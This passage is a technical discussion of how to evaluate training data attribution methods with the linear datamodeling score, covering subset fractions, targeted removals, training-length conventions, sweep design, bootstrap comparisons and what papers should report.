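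A result at α = 0.5 on a small benchmark also may not hold at α = 0.5 on a large dataset. Kreer and colleagues found that every method they tested did better as it assigned scores to fewer examples. Zheng and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.34 for their own method on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, but 0.21 on all 50,000 images. The number of classes also changed, so size may not fully explain the drop.

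### Random subsets and targeted removals

People often use attribution scores to find and remove the most influential training examples. Random subsets test this use poorly at any α. At α = 0.5, a random subset of CIFAR-10 contains about 50 of any 100 chosen images, give or take five. The chance that it lacks ten particular images is about one in a thousand, compared with about one in 10²⁰ at α = 0.99. At α = 0.1, a random subset lacks all ten about a third of the time, but it also lacks about 90% of the other images.

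Targeted removals can also give very different results for two methods with the same LDS, because they depend only on the highest scores. Suppose that 20 training images each raise a query's output by 0.05, and that the effects of the other 49,980 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. Each group accounts for half of the variance in the output across random subsets. Method A scores the 20 images correctly and gives the rest a score of zero. Method B scores the 49,980 correctly and gives the 20 a score of zero. If there are no interactions between images, both methods' predictions have a correlation of about 0.71 with the output at every α. But removing method A's top 20 images lowers the output by 1.0, while removing method B's lowers it by only about 0.07.

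Errors also matter more in a targeted removal. Over a random subset, thousands of overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, but overestimates collect at the top of a ranked list. The top examples are also likely to resemble each other, so their interactions may be stronger than those in a random group.

In one *Bergson* experiment, removing targeted training tokens had a much larger effect than removing the same number at random. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model and used MAGIC to score each training token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

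A good LDS is still some evidence that a method finds the right examples. The method of Zheng and colleagues beat TRAK at α = 0.5, and removing the 1,000 training images it ranked highest, out of 5,000, also changed the generated images more than removing TRAK's top 1,000. *LoRIF* compared the LDS with a test that takes less compute, which trains the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measures how much more probable the query text becomes. The two measures rose together almost linearly across methods and settings, though representation similarity was furthest from the trend. But the LDS and a removal test can disagree, as they did for SOURCE on CIFAR-10.

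Evaluators who care about the top examples should therefore test them directly. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) combines the LDS with a *brittleness test*, which counts how many top-ranked examples one must remove to flip a prediction. Such tests take a lot of compute because, unlike in an LDS evaluation, each method and query needs its own retrained models. Bae and colleagues' version takes up to 1,800 retrainings per method (100 queries, six removal sizes and three seeds).

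### Fixed epochs or fixed steps

If the number of epochs is fixed, a smaller training set also means fewer updates. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues train on half the dataset (α = 0.5) for 24 epochs in batches of 512 images, which takes about 1,172 updates. The same schedule would take about 2,344 updates on the full dataset and 234 at α = 0.1. If an evaluator instead fixed the number of updates at 2,344, each image would appear about 48 times at α = 0.5 and 240 times at α = 0.1, rather than 24.

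Evaluations usually fix the number of epochs. Bae and colleagues hold it constant along with other settings, and Zheng and colleagues also specify training length in epochs. With the number of epochs fixed, a model trained on half the data gets about half as many updates as the original model.

The SOURCE multiplier, $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$ for K updates with learning rate η, roughly estimates the consequences. Training minimizes the average loss, so each remaining example also counts for 1/α times as much as it did in the full dataset. The table combines these two factors for η = 0.1 and 100 updates on the full dataset, assuming the average curvature doesn't change.

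| Curvature | Full dataset | α = 0.5, fixed epochs (50 updates) | α = 0.5, fixed steps (100 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 19.0 |

With fixed steps, both effects double, so the ranking of subsets doesn't change. With fixed epochs, the effect doubles in the sharply curved direction and hardly changes in the flat one. The correct scores can therefore change with α even when no examples are redundant, because the models train for less time. The growth factors again lie between 1 and 1/α, so the lower bounds from the ridge-penalty calculation still apply (0.94 at α = 0.5 and 0.57 at α = 0.1). In real networks, where the curvature changes during training, the difference could be larger.

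Whether training uses fixed epochs or fixed steps could affect a comparison of methods. With fixed epochs, lowering α also leaves models undertrained, and TracIn and SOURCE have beaten influence functions on undertrained models. They might gain at low α for that reason alone. With fixed steps, a network that makes hundreds of passes over a small subset may overfit it.

The relative strength of regularization can also change with subset size. Weight decay added to the average loss keeps the same strength relative to the data when half the examples are removed. The ridge penalty in the earlier calculation was added to the summed loss, so its relative strength doubled. The best learning rate for the full dataset may also differ from the best one for a tenth of it.

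Evaluators should preferably follow the convention that people will use when they act on the scores. They can also retrain on some of the smallest subsets under both conventions. If the ranking of the methods changes, it depends on training length as well as on the data. The choice hardly matters near the full dataset, since the number of updates differs by only 1% at α = 0.99.

### Designing a sweep

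Suppose an evaluator has enough compute for 3,000 retrainings and wants to know whether EK-FAC overtakes TRAK between α = 0.5 and α = 0.99. Fine-tuning BERT on QNLI is a good task for this because it has little seed noise.

The evaluator must first divide the runs between subsets and seeds. With B runs at one fraction and R seeds per subset, there are B/R subsets. Seed noise shrinks the expected gap between the two methods by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where λ is the ratio of noise to signal from the section on training noise. The random error of the gap is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{R/B}$. The gap divided by its error is therefore proportional to

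$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{R+\lambda}}.$$

This is largest with one seed per subset. A second seed lowers it by about a quarter at α = 0.5 and 8% at α = 0.99, but the evaluator needs a second seed to estimate λ. Using the usual five seeds instead of two would lower it by another third at α = 0.5.

To be equally sensitive at every fraction, the evaluator should make B proportional to R + λ. With two seeds and the values of λ extrapolated from Vary and colleagues' measurement at α = 0.5, the 3,000 runs divide as follows:

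| α | λ | Runs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 570 | 285 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 660 | 330 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 1,770 | 885 |

If the two methods' noise-free correlations are 0.5 and 0.4, and their predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the gap for a single query is about 1.6 times its standard error at each fraction. Averaging over queries increases this ratio, which would be about 3.2 if the average were as informative as four independent queries.

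Training networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch would take about 27,500 runs for the same sensitivity, 84% of them at α = 0.99. Replacing 0.99 with 0.95 would cut the total to about 9,600. Since the extrapolated λ may be wrong, it makes sense to start with a pilot of perhaps 30 subsets at each fraction, then divide the remaining runs based on the results.

The evaluator also has to choose which models to compute the scores from. Vary and colleagues followed the usual practice of using full-data models for EK-FAC and half-data models for TRAK. To separate the effect of the formula from that of the models' training data, the evaluator can train ten models on all the data and ten on random halves, then compute both methods' scores from each set. If both methods do better with half-data models at α = 0.5 and with full-data models at α = 0.99, the models' training data matters. If EK-FAC beats TRAK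 with both sets of models at every fraction, the formula matters more.

These 20 models should be separate from the 3,000 used as ground truth, because otherwise the same seed noise could appear in both the predictions and the outcomes and inflate the correlation. The evaluator should also choose settings such as damping without using the final test subsets. Zheng and colleagues chose the damping that gave the highest LDS on the benchmark itself, for both their own method and TRAK. In a sweep, tuning this way only at α = 0.5 could favor whichever method benefits more from tuning at that fraction. Wang and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because it needs no retrained models.

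### Testing whether two methods change places

Both methods should face the same subsets and queries at each fraction. Let Δ(α) be the LDS of EK-FAC minus that of TRAK. The evaluator can then use a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. At each α, draw as many subsets as there were originally, with replacement. Keep both seeds of a subset together.
2. Draw queries with replacement, and use the same queries for both methods at every α.
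3. Recompute Δ at each α.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the values of Δ at each α as its interval.

The results support the expected reversal if the interval for Δ(0.5) is entirely below zero and the interval for Δ(0.99) is entirely above it. A change in the size of the gap is not enough, because if the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, the same method still leads. Comparing separate error bars for the two methods can mislead, because the methods share much of their random error and the bars may overlap even when the difference is clear.

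Published intervals often cover only part of the uncertainty. *LoRIF* resamples queries in its main comparisons, while Bae and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues resample subsets. Resampling only queries ignores the variation from the random draw of subsets. Deng and colleagues repeated their evaluation with five independent sets of subsets, and separately with five training seeds for the models used to compute the scores.

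Drawing subsets with replacement creates ties in the ranks because some subsets appear more than once. In one analysis, Vary and colleagues used a *jackknife*, which avoids these ties. They divided the subsets into 20 groups and recomputed the result without each group in turn. An evaluator could do the same for Δ, although the jackknife would cover only the uncertainty from the subsets.

### What to report

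Readers need the following information to interpret a ranking of methods:

- **The data removed.** This includes α, the number of training examples, and whether the evaluator removed single examples or whole groups. If only part of the training set received scores, α should have a stated denominator.
- **The retraining runs.** Besides M, R and the number of queries, readers need to know whether subsets shared seeds. An estimate of λ at each α shows how much of a low score could be noise.
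- **The training length.** The number of updates and the number of passes at each α make the convention clear. So does a statement of which other settings changed with subset size.
- **The models behind the scores.** For each method, this means the number of models, the fraction of the data used to train them, and how the evaluator chose the settings.
- **The output.** In one experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the same scores had an LDS of 0.31 when the output was the training loss, and less than 0.01 when it was the size of the network's prediction.
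- **The uncertainty of differences.** An interval for the gap between two methods is more useful than one for each score, and it should reflect the choice of both subsets and queries.
- **A result near the intended use.** This could be a second value of α, or a targeted removal if people will use the scores to find the most influential examples.

Papers that include surrogates with interaction terms should also say whether they ranked subsets by summed scores or by direct predictions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example in which the model succeeds only if its training data includes a group from each of two pairs. By symmetry, all four groups have the same score, so all six subsets of two groups have the same sum. But the model succeeds when trained on four of these subsets and fails on the other two, a difference that direct predictions could capture.

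Publishing each subset's members and the outputs of its retrained models would let others evaluate another method, recompute the intervals or correct for noise without training the models again. This would be especially useful at α = 0.9 and above, where retraining results are scarce and an evaluation needs the most runs.
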